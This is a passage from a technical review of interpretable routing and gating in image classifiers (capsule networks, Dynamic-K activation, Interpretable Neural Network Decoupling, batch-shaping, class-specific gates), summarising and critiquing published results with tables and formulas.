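The original experiments tested only a small part of this claim. With a single routing step, the tree has just one level of branches. Sabour and colleagues examined the digit capsules with a decoder, an extra network that learns to redraw the image from the correct digit's vector. Changing one of the vector's 16 numbers made the redrawn digit wider, thickened its strokes, or altered one part, such as the loop of a 6. The final vectors therefore describe how a digit was written, but the researchers did not determine what the primary capsules detect or whether the strongest connections to a digit come from its parts.

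Most of the attention went to the error rates. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and MultiMNIST superimposes two different digits whose bounding boxes overlap by 80% on average. The capsule networks in this table all had a decoder during training:

| Network | Error on MNIST | Error on MultiMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| Capsules, one round of routing | 0.29% | 7.5% |
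| Capsules, three rounds of routing | 0.25% | 5.2% |

One round is equivalent to no routing, because the coefficients are still equal. Most of the improvement on MNIST therefore came without routing. With the decoder, three rounds reduced the error by another 0.04 points, or four of the 10,000 test images. Without it, three rounds (0.35%) did no better than one (0.34%). Routing made a substantial difference on overlapping digits. The capsule networks also had fewer parameters than the networks they were compared with (8.2 million against 35.4 million on MNIST).

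Another test used affNIST, a set of digits with small rotations, stretches and other distortions. After training only on ordinary digits in shifted positions, a capsule network reached 79% accuracy, compared with 66% for a network without capsules. On CIFAR-10, however, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on that dataset. Sabour and colleagues attribute this partly to the varied backgrounds, since capsules work better when they can account for everything in an image.

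### EM routing

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) gives each capsule a probability that its entity is present and a separate 4×4 matrix, the pose, that represents the entity's relation to the viewer. A lower capsule multiplies its pose by a learned matrix to produce a "vote" for the pose of each higher capsule.

Routing then becomes a clustering problem. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between assigning votes to higher capsules and recalculating the centre and spread of each capsule's votes. A higher capsule becomes active when its votes form a tight cluster. Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas describe two advantages in *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*. The spread of a cluster distinguishes good agreement from very good agreement better than the angle between two vectors does. A pose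 of 16 numbers also needs a transformation matrix of only 16 numbers, compared with 256 if the pose were a vector.

Others have found the published accuracy hard to reproduce. The code repository *matrix capsules with em routing* lists 97.8% accuracy for the original and between 74.8% and 95.4% for later implementations. Two of these have results for one, two and three rounds of routing, and both were most accurate with two.

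### Looking for the tree

In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues ran the most extensive search for parse trees, training 121 capsule architectures with one to eight routing layers on digits or CIFAR-10. If routing builds a tree for each image, the coupling coefficients should change from image to image. They measured this variation on a scale from 0, where a capsule's coefficients never change, to 1, where it sends everything to one target at a time and uses all targets equally often. Multiplying the result by the number of usable targets gave a rough count of the targets in use.

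Their main example had 16 capsules in each layer below the ten digit capsules. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Layer | Capsules alive | Variation in coefficients | Targets in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.38 | 3.8 |

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the routing is almost static, because capsules in layers 2 and 3 have fewer than two targets on average. But the third column shows that the coefficients vary about as much in layers 2 and 3 as in layer 1. The target counts are lower mostly because there are too few living capsules to route to.

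A capsule is dead here if its vector stays close to zero for every image, whereas the dead units of Khakzar and colleagues were inactive for one particular image. In the best network with five layers of routing, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead. Mitterreiter and colleagues trace this to training. The correction to a capsule's weights is proportional to its output, and the correction to its output is proportional to its weights, so once both are near zero, neither can recover. In the example above, layer 4 has about six living capsules, too few to provide a separate node for each of the ten digits.

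Two other results contradict the idea that capsules stand for parts. All 16 capsules in the first layer were active for every image, so a capsule's activity did not show whether a digit had a given part. Also, the more the researchers rotated, sheared, resized or shifted an image, the less closely the lengths of the capsules' vectors matched the original lengths. The lengths should have stayed the same if they represented only the presence of a part. This second result also held for the original 2017 architecture, but the measurements of routing and dead capsules come from networks with different first layers and ten rounds of routing.

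Mitterreiter and colleagues also replaced routing with fixed, equal coefficients. This raised accuracy on affNIST by 3 to 8 percentage points in all 21 of the architectures they list as the best. On CIFAR-10, their table shows routing ahead in 19 of 21 architectures and level in the other two, although they write that equal coefficients were better there too. In three cases, the network with equal coefficients barely learned, scoring between 13% and 21%. They ranked both lists by accuracy with routing, which may favour routing somewhat. Still, the claim that routing generally harms accuracy doesn't hold in their data.

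Their evidence on scale is clearer. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 79% with two layers of routing to 69% with four and 43% with six. The original design needs 1.5 million parameters in its routing layer for MNIST, but would need about 44 billion for ImageNet photographs at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. The best ImageNet result they found for any capsule design was 60.07%, when the best convolutional networks and transformers reached about 90%.

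*Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) had already questioned the advantages of capsules by examining the special components of capsule networks one at a time. As Mitterreiter and colleagues summarise it, a component that helped on one task could hurt on another, and capsules were not generally better than a well-chosen convolutional network.

### What the capsules represent

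The capsules might have clear meanings even if no tree exists. The most favourable evidence comes from *On Learning and Learned Representation with Dynamic Routing in Capsule Networks* (2018), which used images with a known two-dimensional structure. Bondarenko and colleagues explain that the images differed by geometric shifts, so a good representation should arrange them on a plane. When they reduced each network's internal outputs to two dimensions, the capsule outputs matched this arrangement better than the outputs of an ordinary convolutional network. This supports the idea that capsules encode position, but it doesn't test whether routing connects parts to wholes.

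In *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023) studied that question using several capsule architectures and four datasets of digits, house numbers, small photographs and celebrity portraits. In the journal version, they concluded that the representations may not be as disentangled or as closely related to parts and wholes as the literature commonly states. A representation is disentangled when each number in a vector controls a separate property.

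Bondarenko and colleagues similarly studied EM routing on MNIST, using a network with four layers of capsules. Changing single numbers in the final pose matrices altered details of handwriting, such as the curve at the top of a 7 or the gap at the top of a 4, rather than the digit's relation to the viewer, which the name "pose" suggests. In the earlier layers, each type of capsule had such similar average activity for all ten digits that the researchers could not identify capsules specific to a digit.

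They then tried to use the routing coefficients to find a pathway. A capsule that sends much more to some targets than to others probably influences the result more than one that divides its output evenly. The researchers averaged the coefficients over the training images, ranked the capsules by this unevenness and masked (switched off) the lowest-ranked ones. The full network's accuracy was 97%. Masking a single layer left it at 96% or 97%, even with up to 58% of the layer's inputs removed. Masking all three layers at once removed about 20% of all capsules and reduced accuracy to 91%.

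This sufficiency test is useful but weak. It includes no comparison with random sets of capsules, so some or all of the surviving accuracy could come from redundancy. The study also averages over all images and all digits, so the remaining capsules are the ones the network needs in general, whereas the original claim was that each image has its own tree. Bondarenko and colleagues call their study preliminary and suggest ranking capsules separately for each class.

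### Finding the parts first

The claim about trees is hard to test on photographs because they rarely come with a list of their parts. For *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) generated images in which lines form characters and characters form words. The software records every part, so they could separate finding parts in an image from assembling them.

They trained the 2017 capsule network and a small, modern convolutional network to name single objects, using between 100 and 60,000 images. With few images, the convolutional network was clearly more accurate. They then trained another convolutional network to locate the parts and gave both models its internal outputs instead of the images. Both models now learned from far fewer examples and performed about equally well.

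Levi and van der Wilk conclude that finding the parts is the bottleneck for capsules. Their result is also unfavourable to routing, which gave no clear advantage over convolution at assembling parts, the task Sabour and colleagues designed it for. In a separate test of assembling parts, which did not include the capsule network, a set transformer with at least two layers had less than a tenth of the error of the other models. A set transformer lets every part influence every other. The study measured how efficiently the models learn and did not look for a tree in the coupling coefficients.

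The 2017 design by Sabour and colleagues assumes that each location contains at most one entity of the type a capsule represents. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) lists this assumption among the problems of capsule models. For example, two wheels of the same kind in one region would need two nodes in the tree but have only one capsule.

Some researchers have kept the idea of a hierarchy but abandoned routing. *Modern GLOM* (2026) argues that routing between N parts and M wholes requires N × M decisions, which is too many for gradient descent to learn. For the original network, this means 1,152 × 10 = 11,520 coefficients per image. The paper proposes removing the need for routing by giving every part its own copy of the vector for the whole. For example, the lips and every other part of a face would each have a copy of the face vector. But the paper's account of how to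 read the hierarchy assumes that the network has already formed one.

*Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (2022) shows what such a hierarchy might look like. Neighbouring image patches that belong together share a vector and form an "island of agreement", with small islands for parts and larger ones for wholes. The evidence consists of pictures of these islands for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, which illustrate the hierarchy but cannot establish that the prediction depends on it.

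A more modest approach is to make only the final capsules readable, so the explanation no longer depends on the route through the earlier layers. *iCaps* (2020) separates the information that matters for the class from the rest and trains each number in a class capsule to represent a distinct concept. On MNIST, these concepts included "being a big circle" and "being a straight line". On three datasets, iCaps was about as accurate as ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network.

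### Dynamic-K: routing with ordinary filters

Sun, Ravi and Singh (2019), in *Adaptive Activation Thresholding*, looked for the benefits of routing in an ordinary convolutional network. They thought EM routing promising but too expensive for large datasets. Their method, Dynamic-K activation, calculates the score of a class from only its K largest weighted inputs instead of all of them:

$$Y_c = \max_{R^c} \sum_{i=1}^{M} R_i^c\, W_i^c\, X_i, \qquad R_i^c \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} R_i^c \le K$$

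Here $X_i$ is the output of filter $i$, $W_i^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $R_i^c$ is a hard gate. Each class has its own gates, and the network resets them for each image. In the cat photograph from the first section, the weighted inputs for "cat" are 6, 2, 0 and 1, and those for "car" are 0, 0, 3 and 2. With K = 2, the cat score is 6 + 2 = 8 and the car score is 3 + 2 = 5. The formula also leaves out negative inputs, since including one would lower the total.

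These gates need no special training method, because the network selects products by size and gradients pass through the selected products as usual. Training updates only the weights that contributed to the scores. Sun and colleagues prove that a closely related algorithm converges at the same rate as ordinary gradient descent.

They illustrate the purpose with a small, invented network that has filters for screens, remote controls and keyboards:

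| Class | Score in an ordinary network | Score with Dynamic-K |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 0.8 screen + 0.4 remote − 0.2 keyboard | 0.5 screen + 0.5 remote |
| Laptop | 1.4 keyboard − 0.2 screen − 0.2 remote | 0.5 keyboard + 0.5 screen |

In the ordinary network, a screen lowers the score for "laptop", although every laptop has one. Training causes this by pushing the weights of competing classes apart. The Dynamic-K weights are much closer to how a person would describe the two objects.

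The negative weight does help distinguish a television from a laptop, however. If only a screen is visible, the ordinary scores are 0.8 for "television" and −0.2 for "laptop", while the Dynamic-K scores are tied at 0.5. A list of an object's parts describes it well but may not be the best way to distinguish it from similar objects.

### Accuracy and readability

The main experiments replaced only the final layer of ResNet-18, which has 512 inputs. Sun and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on Places365, the collection of scenes in 365 classes:

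| K | Places365, top-1 | Places365, top-5 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 53.69% | 83.78% | 95.10% |
| 1 | 27.83% | 57.56% | 95.02% |
| 5 | 53.60% | 84.15% | 95.12% |
| 10 | 53.64% | 84.06% | 95.22% |
| 25 | 53.87% | 84.25% | 95.04% |
| 50 | 53.58% | 84.91% | 95.06% |
| 100 | 53.81% | 83.92% | 95.12% |

From K = 5 upwards, accuracy is practically the same as in the ordinary network. The small gains could be chance, since the table doesn't include repeated runs. Results were similar for a 50-layer network, which reached 54.74% in its ordinary form and 55.00% with K = 25. Accuracy probably collapses at K = 1 on Places365 because many of the 365 scenes contain the same objects, so it takes a combination of filters to tell them apart, whereas ten classes can each have their own filter.

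With K = 5, about 99% of the weights in the final layer were close to zero (below 0.001 in absolute value). This leaves around five of the 512 weights per class, few enough for a person to read. Sun and colleagues also applied Network Dissection and found that smaller K gave filters with higher IoU scores. So although they changed only the last layer, training made the filters before it more specific to single concepts.

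To explain the classification of individual images, Sun and colleagues calculated each filter's share of the winning score. With Dynamic-K, fewer than five filters accounted for about 98% of the score, whereas a separate explanation method applied to the ordinary network left 45% unexplained. But Dynamic-K adds up at most five inputs to produce the score, so its explanation will almost inevitably be that short. The comparison confirms that the explanation is short and accounts for the calculation, but it doesn't show that the filters are named correctly.

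Some of the filter names are doubtful. The three main filters for "airplane cabin" had the labels "airplane cabin", "cockpit" and "laundromat", with IoU scores of 0.22, 0.19 and 0.19, all well above the 0.04 threshold. The "laundromat" label has no obvious connection to airplanes, and the "airplane cabin" label is circular because it doesn't explain how the filter itself recognises a cabin.

The main limitation of Dynamic-K as a pathway is that Sun and colleagues' main evidence concerns a route only one step long, unlike the paths through every layer in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*. In the last layer, the selected filters determine the score by construction, so the route there is causal in a way that the coupling coefficients of a capsule network may not be. Below that layer, every filter still takes part in the calculation for every image, and nothing identifies the units that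 made the airplane-cabin filter active. Sun and colleagues state that the method also works in internal layers and report consistent results in an appendix.

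## Filters selected for each image in every layer

*Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2020) extends Dynamic-K's kind of selection from the last layer to nearly the whole network. The researchers objected that Distillation Guided Routing needs many complicated experiments on a finished network to find its paths. In their design, small modules inside the network choose the filters as it processes each image, so every prediction comes with a path.

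### A module in each layer

Each module takes in the channels that enter its layer and outputs one hard gate for each of the layer's filters. It averages every channel to a single number and passes the averages through two fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs:

$$g = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 s), \qquad z_i = 1 \text{ if } g_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $s$ is the list of averages, $g_i$ is the score of filter $i$ and $z_i$ is its gate. With 512 channels, the first layer reduces the averages to 128 numbers and the second expands these to one score per filter. The first and last convolutional layers of the network have no module.

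Because a module uses only the layer's input, it can set the gates before the filters run, and the network can skip filters whose gates are closed. In a VGG-16 layer with 512 inputs and 512 filters of 3×3, the module adds about 0.03% to the layer's computation. It has about 131,000 weights and uses each of them once per image, while the filters have 2.4 million weights and apply them at 196 positions.

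### Training with noisy rounding

Hard gates give gradient descent no slope to follow, as the first section explained. The researchers used a remedy called Improved SemHash. During training, it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score and calculates two gates from the result $x$:

$$\text{soft gate} = \max\big(0, \min(1,\; 1.2\,\sigma(x) - 0.1)\big), \qquad \text{hard gate} = 1 \text{ if } x > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

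The sigmoid $\sigma$ never reaches 0 or 1, but this stretched version does, at scores of about −2.4 and 2.4. The network uses the soft gates for a random half of the training images and the hard gates for the other half. In both cases, the corrections use the slope of the soft gate. For example, if the score is 0.4 and the noise is −0.7, then $x$ is −0.3. The hard gate is then 0, the soft gate is 0.41, and the slope is 0.29 whichever gate the network uses.

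The noise also discourages gate scores near zero. It flips the sign of a score of 0.4 about a third of the time, but that of a score of 3 only about once in 700 times. If an image needs a filter, training can make that filter's gate reliable by moving its score well away from zero. This should make it safer to remove the noise during testing, when all gates are hard.

### Three added losses

A network with these modules could still open the same filters for every image, so the researchers added three terms to the usual classification loss.

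The mutual-information loss makes the gates depend on the image. The mutual information between an attribute $a$ of the image and the gates $z$ is

$$I(a; z) = H(a) - H(a \mid z)$$

where $H(a)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute and $H(a \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the gates are known. If half the images show cats and half show cars, the uncertainty about the class is one bit. When all images open the same filters, the gates don't reduce it, and the mutual information is zero. When all cats open one set and all cars another, the gates reveal the class and the mutual information is one bit.

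The exact value is hard to compute, so the researchers used a lower bound. At each layer, a small classifier predicts the attribute from the gates alone, and training reduces its error. The researchers describe the attribute as the unique information in an image, but in practice they used the class label. The loss therefore rewards different paths for cats and cars, but not for two different cats.

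The second addition is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It compares the gates with the average outputs of the layer's filters and is meant to keep the outputs of unselected filters low, so that each filter responds only to certain things. In the cat photograph from the first section, the average outputs of the ears, fur, wheels and background filters were 3, 2, 1 and 2. Suppose the gates select ears and fur. When the gates and the outputs are each scaled to add up to 1, the divergence is 0.49. If the wheels and background filters stopped responding to the photograph, it would fall to 0.02.

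The sparsity loss is the difference between the number of open gates and a target share $R$ of the layer's filters. With 512 filters and $R = 0.5$, it is smallest when 256 gates are open. With $R = 0$, it is smallest when all gates are closed, so the classification loss must keep the useful ones open.

### Accuracy and computation

The researchers started from networks that had already finished ordinary training, added the modules and trained them further. The table shows top-1 accuracy and how many times less computation the decoupled networks needed:

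| Dataset and network | Original | Decoupled | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 71.59% | 71.51% | 3.23× |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 67.62% | 2.03× |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 93.17% | 93.08% | 2.0× |
| CIFAR-10, VGGNet | 93.75% | 93.82% | 2.8× |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 95.11% | 94.65% | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 70.43% | 69.72% | 3.0× |
| CIFAR-100, VGGNet | 72.98% | 73.84% | 2.1× |
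| CIFAR-100, GoogLeNet | 77.99% | 77.28% | 2.0× |

VGG-16 lost almost no accuracy, while ResNet-18 lost 2.14 percentage points, which means it classified about 1,070 fewer of the 50,000 validation images correctly. VGG-16 originally needed more than eight times as much computation as ResNet-18 for slightly higher accuracy, so it probably had more redundant filters. VGGNet's gains on the CIFAR datasets may come from the 200 additional epochs (passes through the training data) rather than from the gates.

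The savings in time were smaller than the savings in arithmetic. On an ordinary processor, VGG-16 ran 2.44 times faster and ResNet-18 ran 1.64 times faster. The paper describes its VGG-16 as better than the competing methods, but one of these, Feature Boosting and Suppression, ran 2.97 times faster. Its top-5 accuracy was 89.86%, compared with 90.32% for the decoupled network.

### Always-on, never-on and input-dependent filters

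The paper calls a filter energetic if, after training, it is on for all images, silent if it is off for all images, and dynamic if it is on for only some. Only dynamic filters can make one image's path differ from another's. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, their share grew with depth, which fits the usual view that early layers detect edges and textures common to most images. In one late layer, 60 filters were still on for all 50,000 validation images.

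An experiment with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 shows which loss produces the input-dependent filters:

| Training | Accuracy | Operations (millions) | Input-dependent | Never on | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules only | 93.17% | 118 | 0.30% | 13.25% | 86.45% |
| + sparsity | 92.94% | 63 | 0.24% | 59.60% | 40.16% |
| + sparsity and KL | 92.81% | 117 | 0.00% | 15.22% | 84.78% |
| + sparsity and mutual information | 92.99% | 67 | 29.00% | 32.55% | 38.45% |
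| All three losses | 93.08% | 63 | 30.27% | 35.24% | 34.49% |

With the modules alone, the network could choose a different path for each image but rarely did. The sparsity loss halved the computation by switching off the same filters for every image, which is ordinary pruning. Only the mutual-information loss made a substantial number of gates vary from image to image.

Accuracy differed by at most 0.36 points across the five versions, or 36 of the 10,000 test images. ResNet-56 therefore classifies about equally well with and without separate paths, which gives no reason to think that the paths are a natural part of the solution. Even in the full version, more than half of the filters that ever switch on are on for every image.

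### Clusters by class

To display the paths, the researchers joined each image's gates from all layers into one list and plotted each list as a point on a plane, with similar lists close together. On CIFAR-10, the points for VGGNet, ResNet-56 and GoogLeNet formed groups that matched the ten classes. The researchers concluded that the method successfully decoupled the networks.

This conclusion is correct if decoupling means only that different classes have different paths. But the mutual-information loss trains the gates in every layer to reveal the class, so the groups mainly show that training worked. They would also appear if the network opened filters 1 to 20 for cats and 21 to 40 for cars, even if all 40 detected meaningless mixtures of textures. This objection is inferred from the loss formula, and the paper does not discuss it.

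A related problem is well known from methods that select pixels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined explanation methods that train a selector and a classifier together. One such method reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits while revealing only a single pixel of each image. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) calls this label leakage, meaning that the selector's choice of features changes the probability of a label beyond what the features themselves reveal.

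The decoupled network could work the same way. A closed filter passes a map of zeros to the next layer, so later layers could identify the class from the pattern of zeros. The path would then influence the answer, but its filters would not explain why the image looks like a cat.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) had worried about this in *You Look Twice*. Their design, GaterNet, uses the same noisy rounding, but a separate small network uses the image to set all the gates of the main network at once. The gates of images from the same class tended to be similar, though the groups overlapped. The researchers took the overlap as evidence that the small network was not doing the classification itself. By their standard, the cleaner groups in the decoupled networks would be a warning that the gates were doing the classification.

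GaterNet also provides some evidence for the clusters. It was trained with a penalty on open gates but no mutual-information loss, so similar images can apparently come to share filters without a direct reward for it. However, Chen and colleagues initialised the gating network from one already trained on the same classes, so its internal outputs distinguished those classes from the start.

One result about the decoupled paths is harder to attribute to the loss. For eight ImageNet classes, the researchers tested whether the gates at each layer of VGG-16 formed clusters and, where they did, divided the images into two groups. Artefacts and animals first separated at the seventh convolutional layer, and dog breeds at the ninth. The loss treats all classes alike, so it doesn't require broad categories to separate before narrow ones.

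### Scores for individual concepts

The researchers measured the meaning of single filters with Broden, the collection of labelled images from *Network Dissection*. For each filter and concept, they counted the share of images in which the filter's active region and the labelled region had an intersection over union above 0.01. The filter's score is the share for its best concept. These are the averages:

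| Network and layer | Original | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv2_2 | 0.0637 | 0.0750 |
| VGG-16, conv3_3 | 0.0446 | 0.0669 |
| VGG-16, conv4_3 | 0.0627 | 0.0643 |
| VGG-16, conv5_3 | 0.0787 | 0.0879 |
| ResNet-18, block 1 | 0.0527 | 0.1062 |
| ResNet-18, block 2 | 0.0212 | 0.0268 |
| ResNet-18, block 3 | 0.0477 | 0.0580 |
| ResNet-18, block 4 | 0.0521 | 0.0618 |

All eight averages rose. None of the losses uses the Broden concepts, so the increase is better evidence than the clusters that the filters are meaningful. But the scores are low and the criterion is lenient. Even after decoupling, the average filter in most of these layers matched its best concept in fewer than one image in ten.

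It is also unclear whether selecting filters for each image caused the improvement. The score doubled in the first block of ResNet-18 and rose by about a fifth in the last. If filters in ResNet-18 behave like those in VGG-16, selection varies least from image to image in the early layers, where the gain was greatest. The KL loss or having fewer active filters might explain the improvement instead. Scores for the partial versions in the ablation would help identify the cause, but the ablation results cover only accuracy, computation and the state of the filters.

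### Hiding wheels and cat faces

The occlusion experiments test more directly whether paths carry concepts. The researchers used black blocks to cover the wheels in images of a car, a bicycle and a motorcycle, and recorded which filters in VGG-16 switched off. In the last three convolutional layers, they examined the filters whose active regions best matched the wheels.

Three filters in the twelfth layer, numbers 131, 410 and 474, switched off when the researchers covered the car's wheels. Each had responded to a different part of the wheel. Filter 410 also switched off for the other two vehicles, which the researchers attribute to the wheels' shared texture and shape. No loss requires a wheel detector shared by three classes, and a path that only encoded the class would not need one.

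They also covered the eyes, nose and mouth in images of cats. Filter 385 in the eleventh layer switched off in every case, so they concluded that it responds to the whole face. In the twelfth layer, filter 76 responded only to the mouth and filter 205 only to the nose.

In a related measurement on ResNet-18, they hid a labelled concept, combined the active regions of all the filters that switched off, and compared the result with the concept's true location. The combined regions matched that location about three times as well as the best single filter, though there was little difference in the early layers. This supports the view that concepts are represented by groups of filters, although part of the gain may arise because the combined regions cover a larger area.

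The examples are few, and the researchers chose the filters that fitted the hidden part best. They also didn't test a block of the same size elsewhere on the car, so some filters may have reacted to the black block or the loss of visible area rather than the missing wheel. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) offers a way to reduce this problem in convolutional networks by setting the internal values for the hidden region to zero at several points, which stops the block from influencing later layers.

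Covering a wheel changes the image and thereby the path, so it also doesn't show how the path itself affects the network's answer. Testing this would require leaving the wheel visible, closing the gate of filter 410 and checking whether the network still recognises the car. Melander and colleagues switched off channels in this way in ResNet-50, but the decoupling paper reports no such test.

### Adversarial images

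The researchers also used the paths to detect adversarial images. When they altered photographs of dogs so that ResNet-56 classified them as trucks, the paths differed from those of both real dogs and real trucks. They then trained three standard classifiers to tell real from adversarial ImageNet images by their paths. The decoupled paths gave a higher AUC than Distillation Guided Routing in all nine comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.049. The highest AUC was 0.953, against 0.904 for Distillation Guided Routing.

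The lowest and highest figures for the older method match those in the 2018 paper, so the researchers may have copied them without repeating the experiment. Differences in the attacks or networks could then explain part of the margin.

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) shows how attacks change paths in a different architecture, which has two parts. One part computes gates from the image, and the other uses them to calculate the answer. In the convolutional version, the second part receives no information about the image except the gates, so an attack can succeed only by changing them.

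Rao and colleagues found that attacks make the paths of different classes overlap more. With ordinary training, the gates active for the first two classes had an intersection over union of 59.7% on original images and 78.1% on adversarial ones. After adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, the increase was smaller, from 66.2% to 70.2%. In a version without convolutions, adversarial training also reduced the overlap between the paths for attacked images of two digits in four of the six pairs tested. Attacks on an adversarially trained network might be harder for a path-based detector to detect, because the network's paths change less.

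### Keeping gates variable without class labels

Using class labels is only one way to obtain different paths. McGill and Perona (2017), in *Deciding How to Decide*, reported that layers and branches of dynamically routed networks specialised in different categories of images. Individual filters seem to need more help to specialise, judging by the 0.30% in the ablation. Ehteshami Bejnordi, Blankevoort and Welling (2019), in *Batch-Shaping for Learning Conditional Channel Gated Networks*, also found that many gates became permanently on or off within the first few epochs.

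A "batch-shaping" loss compares each gate's values over a batch of training images with a target distribution that has most of its mass near 0 and 1 and an average of 0.6. A gate that is always open or always closed doesn't fit this distribution, so the loss penalizes it. The researchers weaken the loss as training proceeds and then replace it with a penalty on open gates, so that the network can still fix some gates in one state if this helps.

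On ImageNet, most gates of a 34-layer residual network (ResNet-34) trained with batch-shaping depended on the image. Without batch-shaping, the network reached the same sparsity mainly by switching filters off permanently. Some of the image-dependent gates responded to recognisable kinds of image. For example, one in the fifth block opened for large creatures in water. But Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues looked only at gates that rarely open, because these are more specialised, so their examples don't describe the typical gate.

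Batch-shaping uses no class labels, so any connection between its gates and categories comes from the classification task itself. It also reduced computation by about half with little loss of accuracy. ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8% with 54% less computation, and a version with 20% less computation reached 74.0%. The 50-layer network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.7% with about half the computation.

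Chen and colleagues are unusual in comparing gated networks with ordinary ones of the same size. GaterNet raised the ImageNet accuracy of the 101-layer ResNet from 76.64% to 78.49%, but an ordinary network with more filters and a similar number of weights reached 78.11%. For ResNet-34, the larger ordinary network outperformed GaterNet, 74.64% to 73.96%. Most of GaterNet's gain in accuracy therefore comes from its size.

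*Manifold Regularized Dynamic Network Pruning* (2021) uses the similarity between images instead of class labels. It measures this similarity from the network's internal outputs and trains the channel selections for two images to be as similar as the images are. Two cats in different poses can then have somewhat different paths. The objection to the clusters also applies here, because the loss trains similar images to have similar paths.

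### Whether the variation matters

Most research on networks that adapt to each image aims to make them faster. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) reviews 163 papers on computer vision and related work with several sensors, published between 2016 and September 2025. It defines these networks as ones that can adjust the amount of computation to the difficulty of the input, and reports that the field has no common protocol for comparing them.

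Efficiency figures can give little information about the paths images take. For example, *Latency-aware Unified Dynamic Networks for Efficient Image Recognition* (2023) found that about half the channels were active on average throughout a 101-layer network. This could mean that every channel is on for half the images, or that half the channels are always on and the others never are.

Even when gates vary between inputs, the variation may not affect performance. Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, devised a test for this and applied it to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They recorded the gates for every input, disconnected the part that computes them, and ran the network again with gates from another input or with fixed averages. If performance hardly changes, the network doesn't need gates that fit the input.

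In one design with soft gates, the gate values varied between inputs, but replacing them with a fixed average for each layer preserved 98.7% of the benefit over a single average for the whole network. In another model, using the values from a different input sharply increased the error. The variation alone would not have distinguished the two models.

The same exchange would be a useful test of the decoupled network. The network could process a photograph of a cat using the gates recorded for a different cat, and then using those recorded for a car. If the other cat's gates worked just as well, the path would be specific to the class rather than to the individual image. If the car's gates made the network classify the cat as a car, the gates themselves would carry information about the class, as in the single-pixel experiment.

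Recent work also selects channels for each image purely to explain a prediction. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) improves class activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image that support a class. It ranks the channels by their contribution for each image and gradually reduces the weight of the lower-ranked ones instead of keeping a fixed number. The selection affects only the map, so it cannot lower the network's accuracy, but the lower-ranked channels still take part in the prediction.

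## Filters reserved for particular classes

Some designs reserve a group of filters for each class rather than selecting filters separately for each image, so a person has to examine only one path for all images of cats. The main examples are the Class-Specific Gate (CSG) (Liang and colleagues, 2020) and the design in *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Both reserve filters only in a late convolutional layer, usually the last, because filters there respond to high-level features such as objects and their parts. All classes share the filters in earlier layers.

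### Filter-class entanglement

In an ordinary network, a filter responds to several classes and a class activates many filters. *CASE* (2025) counted the active channels in a late layer of several standard networks and found several hundred active for a typical class in most of them. Guo and colleagues point out that a class can correspond to any combination of filters. A layer with 128 filters has 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

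This entanglement makes a network hard to interpret and steer. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a filter with a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. A search for filters associated with cats would find it, but amplifying it strengthens "dog" more than "cat". In early trials, trying to make the network classify a dog as a cat sometimes raised the probability of "dog". Using only filters that responded most strongly to the target class increased the success rate from 58.9% to 76.3%.

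Sharing some filters between classes is still useful. Cats and dogs both have fur, so a network with one fur filter for both can use its other filters for something else. Earlier designs with class-specific filters did not take this into account. The assignment of filters to classes was fixed in advance, usually with the same number for each class. CSG and PICNN instead learn the assignment during training.

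### The Class-Specific Gate

CSG adds a table $G$ of soft gates with one row per class and one column per filter. On the standard path, the classifier receives all the maps of the last convolutional layer. On the gated path, the network first multiplies each map by its gate in the row for the image's correct class. Training minimizes

$$\text{CE}(y, \tilde y) + \lambda_1\, \text{CE}(y, \tilde y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1, g)$$

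where CE is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the correct class, and $\tilde y$ and $\tilde y^{G}$ are the predictions of the standard and gated paths. The last term is a penalty that applies only when the sum of all gates, $\lVert G \rVert_1$, exceeds a limit $g$.

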